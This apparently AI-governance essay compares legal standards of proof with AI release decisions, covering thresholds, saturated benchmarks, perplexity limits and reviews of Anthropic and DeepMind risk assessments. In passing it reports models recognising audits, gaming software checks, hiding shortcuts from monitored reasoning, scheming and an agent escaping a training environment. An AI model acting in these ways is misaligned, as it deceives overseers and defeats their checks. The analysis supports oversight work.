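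Even so, the developer's argument is bad. A company that had tested nothing could make the same argument as one that had tested for months, so accepting it would remove a reason to test. The figure also depends on which models the developer counts. Most of the 5,000 were probably much weaker than the new one, and there may be only three with similar abilities, or none. Unlike the rodeo organisers, the developer could get better evidence, so there is good reason to insist on some evidence about the particular model.

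### The conjunction problem

Safety arguments usually have many steps. If ten independent claims are each 95 per cent likely to be true, the probability that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. Courts in England and America appear to ignore this. A plaintiff who must prove two things and proves each to 70 per cent has met the civil standard on both, but if the two are independent, the probability that both are true is only 49 per cent.

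Barrett and colleagues met the same difficulty when they examined a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks, the claim that people would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. The argument for this claim had seven components, and each needed about 99.3 per cent confidence for the whole to reach 95 per cent. An argument with ten independent steps would need 99.99 per cent confidence at each step to reach 99.9 per cent overall. Nobody can estimate future attackers' behaviour with anything like that precision.

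The numbers are less of a problem than they seem, because the ten claims may not be independent. If the claims tend to be true or false together, the probability that all ten are true can be as high as 95 per cent. It can't be lower than 50 per cent, because each claim has a 5 per cent chance of being false, and those chances add up to 50 per cent.

More importantly, a defendant is guilty only if every element of the crime is present, whereas a model may be safe even if one step in its safety case is wrong, because the steps are only a way of showing that it is safe. The 60 per cent is the probability that the argument holds, so the other 40 per cent is not the chance of a disaster.

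Developers can also support one claim with several arguments. If two independent arguments each have a 10 per cent chance of failing, there is only a 1 per cent chance that both fail. Corroboration of this kind depends on the arguments being independent. Two arguments that rely on the same biology test can fail together, just as two security cameras pointed at the same spot will both film the same lookalike.

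Turning the overall figure into a pass mark would be unwise because it would encourage developers to make vague arguments. If a developer replaces one vague step with three explicit ones, the calculated confidence will usually fall, even though the model is the same and the argument is clearer.

### Comparing whole explanations

Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo, two American scholars of evidence law, think the conjunction problem comes from a mistaken picture of how people decide facts. On their account, known as relative plausibility, jurors compare whole explanations of the evidence instead of putting a probability on each element and multiplying. In a civil case, the side with the more plausible explanation wins. In a criminal case, jurors should convict if there is a plausible explanation on which the defendant is guilty and none on which he is innocent.

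In Veit's case, the slaughtered pig explains the blood on the knife but not why a neighbour of good reputation reports seeing him stab the miller. To acquit him, jurors would need a plausible story in which the neighbour was lying or mistaken.

Reviewers could treat a test result in the same way. If a model scores 43 on the biology test, it may lack the skill, or a software fault may have cut off its answers. If the answers are complete but wrong, and using the model did not help novices in the laboratory, only the first explanation fits all the evidence. Reviewers who work like this have to spell out how the model could be dangerous despite its score, which they might never do if they only checked the score against a limit.

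But the best available explanation may still be poor. In 1976 a cargo ship, the *Popi M*, sank in calm weather in the Mediterranean. Its owners told the court that a submerged submarine had hit it, while the insurers suggested wear and tear. The trial judge thought a submarine collision extremely improbable, but he accepted it because he found wear and tear even harder to believe. The House of Lords overturned his decision in 1985, holding that a judge may find neither explanation proved, in which case the side with the burden of proof loses.

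Allen and Pardo's criminal standard is stricter than a choice of the better story, but it still depends on the word "plausible". Most people would set aside an explanation as implausible if it had a 1 per cent chance of being true. For a release with a limit of 0.1 per cent, that explanation is ten times as probable as the decider can accept. Anyone reasoning holistically therefore needs some idea of how improbable a danger must be before they may ignore it, and this depends on B and L.

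According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brian Hedden and Mark Colyvan reply that believers in probability can also be holistic. They can estimate the probability of the whole claim from all the evidence, without multiplying the probabilities of its parts. This keeps the B/(B + L) rule usable, but it makes the estimate harder for an outsider to check.

### Which legal lessons carry over

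A release decision should not tolerate as much error as a criminal trial does. If a company required only 91 per cent confidence that a model was safe, it could release one with almost a one in eleven chance of being unsafe. A release decision also should not be final in the way an acquittal is. Many legal systems protect acquitted people from a second trial so that they can get on with their lives, but a company should keep examining a model for as long as people use it.

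Some exclusion rules should not apply to release decisions either. Germany bans statements obtained through ill-treatment, even true ones, to protect the rights of the accused. If an employee breaks a confidentiality agreement to reveal a test result showing that a model is dangerous, the people deciding on its release should read that result.

The lessons about sources of evidence carry over much better, because they apply whether the evidence concerns the past or the future. Independent corroboration helps in both settings, and so does a challenge from someone who wants to find a fault. Lee argues that admitting more evidence does not by itself bring a court closer to the truth, and that courts should aim for findings they can justify within a sound procedure. Release committees could adopt the same aim.

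Negative rules of proof may even suit release decisions better than they suited trials. A court that lacked an honest eyewitness could not create one, but a developer that lacks the required evidence can usually run another test or start with a smaller release. This advantage lasts only while developers can obtain the evidence. If models become too capable for the required tests, developers, like medieval magistrates, will have to give up the result they want or find a way round the rule.

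## How do fixed thresholds fail when AI models are tested?

By 2026 some of the best tests of AI ability were saturated, meaning that the newest models could do almost everything in them and evaluators could no longer use them to tell models apart or rule anything out. METR, the outside evaluator, had this problem with its best-known measure, the "time horizon". METR times people on a set of software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes about half the time.

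METR (2026) noted in a progress report that most tasks in the original set took people eight hours or less. In March, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gave an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When a model passes nearly every task, there are few failures on which to base an estimate. The set also had few very long tasks, and METR had guessed how long a person would need for many of them.

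Suppose a company's policy required stronger safeguards once a model reached a time horizon of 24 hours. The best estimate for Opus 4.6 is half that, but the interval around the estimate extends to almost three times the threshold, so the test can't show whether the model has reached it.

Saturation can lead to either kind of error. If a company may call a model safe only when it scores under 50, and every new model scores 95, the rule will hold back harmless models along with dangerous ones. Comparing models can lead to the opposite error, releasing a dangerous one. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers may clear a new model because it does worse than an older one they already judged safe. This is reasonable if the older model scored 60 and the new one scores 43. But if they scored 98 and 97, the new model may be far more capable, and the one-point difference is not evidence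 against that.

The obvious remedy for a saturated test is a harder one. For the results it published in November, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents these results, also describes the capabilities as "getting harder to measure". In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. These tasks will probably take longer to saturate, but a computer cannot mark an evaluation design, so a threshold that relies on such tasks needs expert judgement to produce the score.

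Even when a test is not saturated, equal steps on its scale may not be equal steps in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a company promises to act while its models are still a factor of ten below a limit, how much warning this gives depends heavily on where the limit is.

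### Sampling error at the cut-off

A test is only a sample of what a model can do. If a model would succeed at 55 per cent of all tasks of some dangerous kind, and is tested on 100 of them chosen at random, its expected score is 55, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.55 × 0.45), or about 5. A company that clears any model scoring under 50 would clear this one about 13 per cent of the time by chance.

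The company can lower the pass mark or use more tasks. The table compares these options for the 55 per cent model, which ought to fail, and for a model with a true success rate of 45 per cent, which ought to pass:

| Rule for clearing a model | Chance that the 55% model passes | Chance that the 45% model passes |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 out of 100 | 13% | 82% |
| Under 45 out of 100 | 2% | 46% |
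| Under 200 out of 400 | 2% | 97% |

Lowering the pass mark prevents most of the wrong releases, but it also holds back more than half of the harmless models. Using four times as many tasks reduces both errors. The extra tasks are cheap when a computer marks the answers, but very expensive when each one requires a novice to work at a laboratory bench.

Repeated testing makes the problem worse. If the company may retest with 100 fresh tasks after each failure, the 55 per cent model has about a 35 per cent chance of passing at least once in three attempts. The rule therefore has to fix the number of attempts as well as the pass mark. One advantage of fixed thresholds is that anyone who knows the rule can calculate these error rates before the test and object if they are too high.

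### Weak elicitation

More tasks don't help if the testers bring out too little of what the model can do. A model that scores 43 with a simple prompt might score 57 with better tools, more time to reason or a few examples of good answers. Unlike sampling error, which can push a score either way, weak elicitation only lowers it. Where a low score permits release, the rule favours the company that tests least thoroughly. Anthropic's review of its first year under its own policy found that some tests had not let the model reason step by step, which suggests that weak elicitation can happen without bad intent.

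A model's score can depend heavily on how it is tested, as a case from December 2026 shows. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared his company's models with OpenAI's using Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many tests into a single scale. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4. However, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the figures, points out that Anthropic ran its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the publicly available one. If the industry had agreed on a limit of 178, nobody could tell from these figures whether Astra was really under it.

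A rule can reduce the problem by specifying the testing effort as well as the score. It might require a version of the model that does not refuse requests, a list of tools and a minimum number of hours of work by specialists. But the rule will leave out any technique discovered after it is written, and attackers can use that technique.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Its score then measures its behaviour under test conditions, but the release decision depends on how it will behave in ordinary use. A model can do this without planning to deceive anyone. Training rewards it for doing well on many graded exercises, so it may learn to respond one way to anything that resembles an exercise and another way to everything else.

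Anthropic ran an automated audit of misaligned behaviour on four recent models, in which lower scores are better. According to 机器之心, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79 and Fable 5.2 2.67. A pass mark of 2.7 would have cleared only Fable 5.2, but that model also had the highest score for awareness that it was being tested. It may be the best-behaved of the four or the best at noticing the audit, and the audit score does not distinguish between these explanations. Kaplan accepts that the evidence is preliminary for this reason.

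To separate the two explanations, an evaluator can look at what the model wrote before it acted. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, in what is called a chain of thought, and this sometimes mentions that a situation looks like a test. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), reports in *An Alien Mind* that the company can rely on this evidence less and less. Newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any. Their reasoning is also increasingly mixed with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers often have to supervise those messages.

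### Training aimed at the measure

Developers train models on whatever they can score, so the abilities they measure tend to improve first. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that recent acceleration was concentrated in mathematics and programming. Developers have targeted both, and a computer can check the answers, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. Progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks that are harder to check.

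When a company trains a model on questions like those in a test, the effect on a threshold depends on what the test measures. A score for dangerous ability may exaggerate the danger, in which case the company will at worst be too careful. A score for good behaviour may rise while behaviour elsewhere stays the same. Pachocki describes this weakness in training that rewards aligned actions, which works well in the average case but depends on how many situations the training covered and how the model generalises to new ones.

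Training can also damage the evidence. Suppose a company wants a model to stop taking shortcuts, such as making software pass its checks without doing the job they are meant to verify. The company penalises the model whenever its written reasoning mentions a shortcut. Before the penalty, the model takes shortcuts in 30 of every 100 tasks and mentions them in 20 of those. Afterwards, it might still take shortcuts in 30 but mention them in only 5. A rule that limited how often shortcuts could appear in the reasoning would then make the model look much safer, although its behaviour had not improved.

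When a company trains a model until its reasoning contains the words that a rule rewards, that reasoning resembles a confession under torture. Both reflect the pressure more than the facts, and anyone who reads them without knowing about the pressure will overrate them as evidence.

One important difference is that torture made innocent people confess, while the penalty removes true admissions. Another is that a prisoner suffers and chooses what to say, whereas training changes the model itself, so its later reasoning may be unreliable even when nobody is applying pressure. The company can also search the model's finished work for shortcuts it did not mention, but a medieval judge had no similar way to find out how many confessions were false.

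AI developers could adapt Germany's ban on coerced statements by disregarding a model's written reasoning as evidence of safety if training had rewarded or penalised that reasoning. OpenAI already tries not to supervise the reasoning because, as Pachocki explains, the model then has no direct incentive in training to hide its aims there. The company also hid an early model's reasoning from users, partly to protect it from training pressure. The rule would be hard to apply strictly now that reasoning is mixed with conversation.

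### The dispute over perplexity

Most of these problems arise because someone has to design the tests, so a measure that needs no test questions would help. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) proposes using perplexity. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, and perplexity measures how well it does this. If a model always gives the correct next word a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. If the probability is 1/2, its perplexity is 2. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss means better prediction.

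Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would promise not to cross a limit until they understood their models well enough and had better tools for monitoring them. They would also agree on common ways to test models and check one another's safety claims. This kind of limit would take effect long before a release decision, because a developer knows a model's perplexity as soon as pretraining ends.

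The measure has several advantages. It summarises a broad range of abilities in one number and does not saturate as easily as ordinary tests. It may signal abilities that nobody has thought to test for. It is also available before reinforcement learning, which can carry risks of its own. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures to start the discussion, although they help competitors see where the company stands.

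But the number does not show which dangers arise at which level. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI development, as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear where on the scale. Someone would still have to choose a limit without knowing which dangerous abilities might appear beyond it.

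On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, included the idea in a broader proposal (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Developers would agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Altman and Brockman call perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ" and want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The essay does not specify where that limit should be, who would check that companies complied, or what would happen to those that did not.

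Altman and Brockman argue that shared rules are needed so that careful companies do not fall behind. In September, OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a training environment. This supports setting a common numerical limit, because a company that stops alone loses ground to its competitors, and it would lose much less if they all had to stop at the same point.

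### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan answered on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures. He concedes that loss is "an excellent research tool" for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, and he thinks it reflects ability far better than the amount of computing power used in training. He would keep it as an early warning but objects to using it as a limit.

The first is that loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives the figures for seven models, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

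| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The three Sonnets have almost the same loss, but the last scores more than ten points higher than the first. The comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3 is stronger evidence against Pachocki's proposal. If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, the rule would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 scores 12 points higher.

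The table also shows OpenAI's losses at around 0.9 and Anthropic's at around 0.28, although the models have similar capability scores. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) explains that OpenAI measured its figures on its own code, and Mowshowitz notes that loss also varies with how a company divides text into pieces. A shared limit would need a shared test text and a shared way of calculating the result. Without these, outsiders can use loss to follow one company's progress over time but not to compare two companies.

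Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily make its loss look worse. It could change how training winds down, add other training goals, or measure the loss on text in an unfamiliar format. None of these changes has to weaken the finished product, and customers do not pay for low loss. Ivanov gives an extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, however capable it is, because it gives zero probability to a letter that does occur.

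Kaplan thinks a capability index is harder to manipulate, because a company that wanted a low score would have to sell a worse product or lie about the result, and auditors could catch the lie. He is right about products on sale, which anyone can test. But a company could also get a low score for an unreleased model by making little effort to elicit its capabilities. A limit on loss would not have this weakness.

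His third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and a mistake in one environment's rewards can teach a model to chase scores. In the audit described above, the models with stronger pretraining also behaved better, but this is weak support because the best performer was also the model most aware of being tested. On the other side, OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without written reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this finding but expects AI monitors to improve as well.

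Ivanov examined 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on the Epoch index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models. Progress without better pretraining was therefore 52 per cent as fast, with a 95 per cent interval of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, which would be a large effect for such a simple rule. But Ivanov doubts that the result will transfer neatly, and companies that could no longer improve pretraining would probably put more effort into everything else.

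Kaplan's figures are a strong case against using perplexity alone, but a weaker one against Pachocki's proposal, which included "other measurements". Kaplan also wants several measures, including a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly argues that the share of development work done by AI, and progress in monitoring it, deserve at least as much attention as performance measures. The two companies' positions are closer than the exchange suggests, but neither has proposed a number.

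### When the measure loses its meaning

A limit on loss can also fail because the relationship between loss and ability changes. OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, according to Cotra and Denain. A company would have taken about four and a half years to reach a limit set 0.1 below the current level at the old pace, but would take about eight months at the new one. Capability scores did not speed up nearly as much, so a given fall in loss came with a smaller gain in ability than before.

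The laws of California and New York have the same problem with their limit of 10²⁶ training operations, a measure of computing power. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that such a measure once made sense because better models required more computing power, and regulators could track who was buying it and predict roughly what it would produce. But in December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ operations, in many cases far less. Some of these were among the most capable models in the world. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding the limit in any single training run.

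Anthropic has asked since June for the limit to be lowered to 10²⁵ operations. That would cover more of today's models, but with better algorithms, developers could fall below the new limit too.

### Learning or retreat?

If measures go out of date like this, companies must be able to change their thresholds. But the need for a change often becomes obvious just as a model is about to cross a threshold, when the company also has the most to gain from changing it. Anthropic narrowed its security requirement eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, and it revised its definition of doubled AI progress twice in the year it announced that it had met that threshold. Despite the timing, any of these changes could reflect a better understanding of the risk.

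Suppose the company with the biology test has a new model that scores 57, above its limit of 50. Its staff look into the result and find that 20 of the 100 questions are on the internet with their answers. The model got 19 of these right, probably from memory. On the other 80 questions it got 38 right, or 47.5 per cent. The company drops the 20 questions and clears the model.

The correction is sound, because a model can remember an answer without being able to diagnose a failed experiment. But if the model had scored 43, nobody would have looked for faults in the test, and one that made the score too low might have been missed. When a company checks only the results it dislikes, its corrections will nearly always favour release, even if each one is correct. The company would do better to search for leaked questions before every test and apply any correction to earlier models as well.

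Other signs help to show whether a company is changing a rule because it has learned something or because it is backing away from a commitment. A company that has learned something can usually show what was wrong with the old measure, and would sometimes make its rule stricter. METR made its test more informative by adding harder tasks when the old ones became too easy. A company looks more suspicious if it replaces a number with a phrase such as "adequate evidence" just before a result is due. The limits Altman and Brockman propose could loosen as safety methods improve, so the limits would be easier to trust if developers agreed in advance on what would count as an improvement.

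Even a poor number helps here, because people outside the company can see it change. If the limit was 50 in the spring and is 60 in the autumn, the company has to explain the difference. Outsiders have much less to go on when a decision rests on private evidence. METR's staff had extensive access to assess how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. Readers could see METR's conclusions but could not check most of the reasoning behind them. A month later, Anthropic published its loss figures from 2023 onwards, and anyone could see how quickly they were falling.

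## How does expert judgement fail when AI models are assessed?

When a company's tests are saturated, it has to rely more on people's opinions. Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so in February 2026 the company asked 16 of its own staff whether the model could do a junior researcher's job. Their answers became the main evidence for a much broader conclusion in that month's Risk Report, that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is an unusually full public account of how a company reached such a judgement. METR saw the survey questions and summaries of what happened after staff had answered them.

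### Sixteen colleagues and one question

The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 45 per cent had to give the same answer as someone who put it at 1 in 10,000. If all 16 respondents had thought the chance was 30 per cent, they would all have chosen this answer, and Anthropic could have truthfully reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold.

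The 50 per cent line also shifted the burden of proof. Anthropic wanted to rule the ability out, but the survey could show only that staff thought it less likely than not, which is not enough for a developer who has to show that a model is safe. METR suggests adding an answer such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people give any percentage.

Five of the 16 first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them by direct message and concluded that they had been forecasting "an easier or different threshold" or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Checking whether people understood a question is reasonable, but Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk. If any of the other 11 had misread the question, nobody would have found out. People may also find it harder to stand by an awkward answer in a conversation with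 a colleague than on a form. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed these five hard, though it had seen only summaries of the exchanges.

One of the five did not directly answer the question after the follow-up. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR proposed the more accurate summary that, after the follow-up, 15 people put the chance below 50 per cent and one had not directly answered.

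The wording may have influenced the answers too. Anthropic titled the survey "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and told staff at the start that it was one of the main inputs for ruling that safety level in or out, so they knew what their answers could lead to. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so staff could also see which answer their employer expected.

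The sample was only 16 people, who all worked for the same company and probably shared many impressions of the model. METR also doubts that staff can judge such things accurately. Its randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity made it sceptical of what people say in surveys about AI's effect on their work. It is especially sceptical when people have to estimate the most a model could do after spending little time with it.

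METR called the limited choice of answers a "significant" issue and the framing, follow-up and sample size "minor" ones. It called none of them critical. That seems fair for each fault separately, but several of them favour the same conclusion, whereas random mistakes would have fallen on both sides. The framing and the selective follow-up could both make the model look less capable, and the miscounted answer made the result look more unanimous. Anthropic also left out the word "modest" when it described the tool improvements in its report, which made the finding sound stronger.

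Assessors can bias a result without intending to. People who expect a certain result tend to write questions with that result in mind, and then challenge the answers that surprise them. Motivated reasoning often works through small choices like these, each of which has an innocent explanation.

### From the survey to "very low"

Even a well-designed survey could not have supported the conclusion alone, because the argument also relied on two assumptions. Anthropic assumed that the danger would come only once AI could fully automate research. METR objected that progress could speed up enormously before then, for example if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction. Anthropic also treated AI research as an early sign of what would happen in other sciences. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument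 for it, ideally one that compared AI with human experts in several fields.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) explains that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed because its own evaluations indicated that the model could not do such research, and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of science.

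Anthropic had no record of public use when it decided to release Opus 4.6, so the months of use that followed can't justify that decision. They show that the conclusion was right about this model, but not that a survey like this would catch a dangerous one. Anthropic expected such assessments to become "substantially more ambiguous". If it used the same method for a stronger model, it would again have to decide before any record of public use existed.

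### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's next Risk Report led to a different kind of disagreement. In the public version, from August, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", the level at which its threshold for AI research applies. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which METR was able to read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

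The public sentence summarised the central estimate fairly but left out how uncertain the company was. METR, whose own calculation gave 1.97, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Readers of "roughly two" would have known that the estimate was close to the threshold.

In its November 2026 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but finds it "plausible" that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Both findings can be true because an early warning should come before the danger. But if experts decide whether the warning applies based on how much danger they see, the warning may come too late. Anthropic declared the threshold met five days after the review. If it had done so in August, the extra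 precautions in its policy would have applied about three months earlier.

METR made its own estimate of the acceleration as well. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on it, interviewing staff about fifteen times and studying internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. The results differed widely depending on the method:

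| What METR looked at | Result |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's scores on a combined capability index, compared with its earlier trend | 1.9 times as fast (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores under other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with every developer's models included | 1.4 times |
| Informal polls in which staff rated their own speed-up by choosing an emoji | about 12 times on average |
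| METR's overall judgement | about twice as fast, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The staff polls measure something else, since people who work 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run to finish. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. But they give reason for caution about using staff impressions to measure progress, especially after a survey of 16 staff had settled the question for Opus 4.6.

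The overall figure is still a holistic judgement, but METR gave a range and disclosed that its team was not unanimous, whereas Anthropic's survey did neither. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. That guess is harder to assess, because Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share and outsiders cannot see some of METR's evidence.

METR notes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from this assessment had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might therefore have reached a different conclusion, whereas readers could have trusted almost any honest evaluator to report clear evidence correctly. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

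### Google DeepMind's case on scheming

Google DeepMind had published much more of its reasoning about one danger, so outsiders could examine that reasoning without special access. In a 2025 safety case, the company argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. To do so, a model would need to avoid detection as well as the most skilled people can, and to have situational awareness, meaning an understanding of what it is and the circumstances it is in. Google DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

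For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six reviewers led by Stephen Barrett each spent about one day a week for three months examining DeepMind's argument. They praised the company for stating its argument clearly and publishing its tests, but they couldn't tell whether anyone had used the safety case to decide on Gemini's release or whether it was only a research exercise. This matters because a release committee needs to know what a safety case covers and which dangers the committee must assess in some other way.

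Several terms in the safety case were also too vague. Google DeepMind did not define "severe harm", and had written elsewhere that society should decide what counts as severe. The reviewers had to supply their own definition, which included any single incident with losses above $1 billion. "Internal deployment" could mean deployment to a few research teams or to all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail. The reviewers also did not know whether "the model" included the tools and memory that people might attach to it, so two experts could accept the same safety case while having very different systems in mind.

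The weakest premise was that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. Google DeepMind used this premise to argue that a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause such harm. The company described its evidence as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph on how oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company.

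They offered two counter-examples, both accidents that involved no stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused losses estimated at $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

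Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion limit, and Google may have better controls than either company had. But the CrowdStrike case alone shows that the premise is not true of workplaces in general. If a careless employee can do that much damage with one approved change, a model with the same access might do so deliberately without being especially good at hiding.

The safety case also shows how deference can make evidence seem stronger than it is. Google DeepMind cited "expert consensus" for the claim that a dangerous model would need at least basic situational awareness. The reviewers traced this consensus to two sources and concluded that the sources supported the weaker claim that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety. A busy decision-maker who read "expert consensus" would have had little reason to check the sources.

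Vague standards can affect an assessment's conclusion. Anthropic, for example, argued in its August report that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour was "very unlikely" and that any resulting catastrophe was "somewhat likely to be mitigated". A reader who takes these phrases to mean 1 per cent and 80 per cent would put the chance of an unmitigated catastrophe at 0.2 per cent at most (1% × 20%). A reader who takes them to mean 5 per cent and 60 per cent would put it at 2 per cent at most (5% × 40%), ten times as high. Unless the writer ties such phrases to numbers, both readers can agree with every sentence and still disagree about whether the risk is acceptable.

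When evidence has no fixed weights, assessors can also easily admit a problem and keep the same conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, complains that Anthropic concedes versions of his objections at several points in the August report but keeps its conclusions. Those conclusions may still be right, since a real weakness can be too small to matter. But readers can't tell how many such admissions it would take for Anthropic to change them.

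### Evaluators inside the company

One response to these failures is to bring in people who don't share the company's interests and let them see what employees see. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun work on these terms. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic had given the six team members workspace and company equipment. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators can study this material and tell the public their conclusions.

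Evaluators with this kind of access could have prevented some of the survey's faults. METR read the questions weeks after staff had answered them, too late to change the wording. An evaluator already inside the company could have asked for a lower answer option beforehand, or sat in on the follow-up conversations.

How much the public learns from embedded evaluators depends on what they may publish. Under an earlier agreement, Anthropic could veto METR's review of the February report. It could also veto a later review of the August report's section on misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe that later review as relatively lightweight in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the company gave up its veto for the embedded team but kept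 the right to redact.

| METR's publication | What METR worked from | Redaction by Anthropic | Veto by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the research section of the February report (May) | The report, an unpublished supplement and correspondence | Allowed, but not used | Allowed, but not used |
| Review of the misalignment section of the August report (October) | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Allowed, but not used | Allowed, but not used |
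| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic (November) | Extensive internal data and about fifteen interviews | Allowed, and used on most of the evidence METR found most informative | Not allowed under the October terms |

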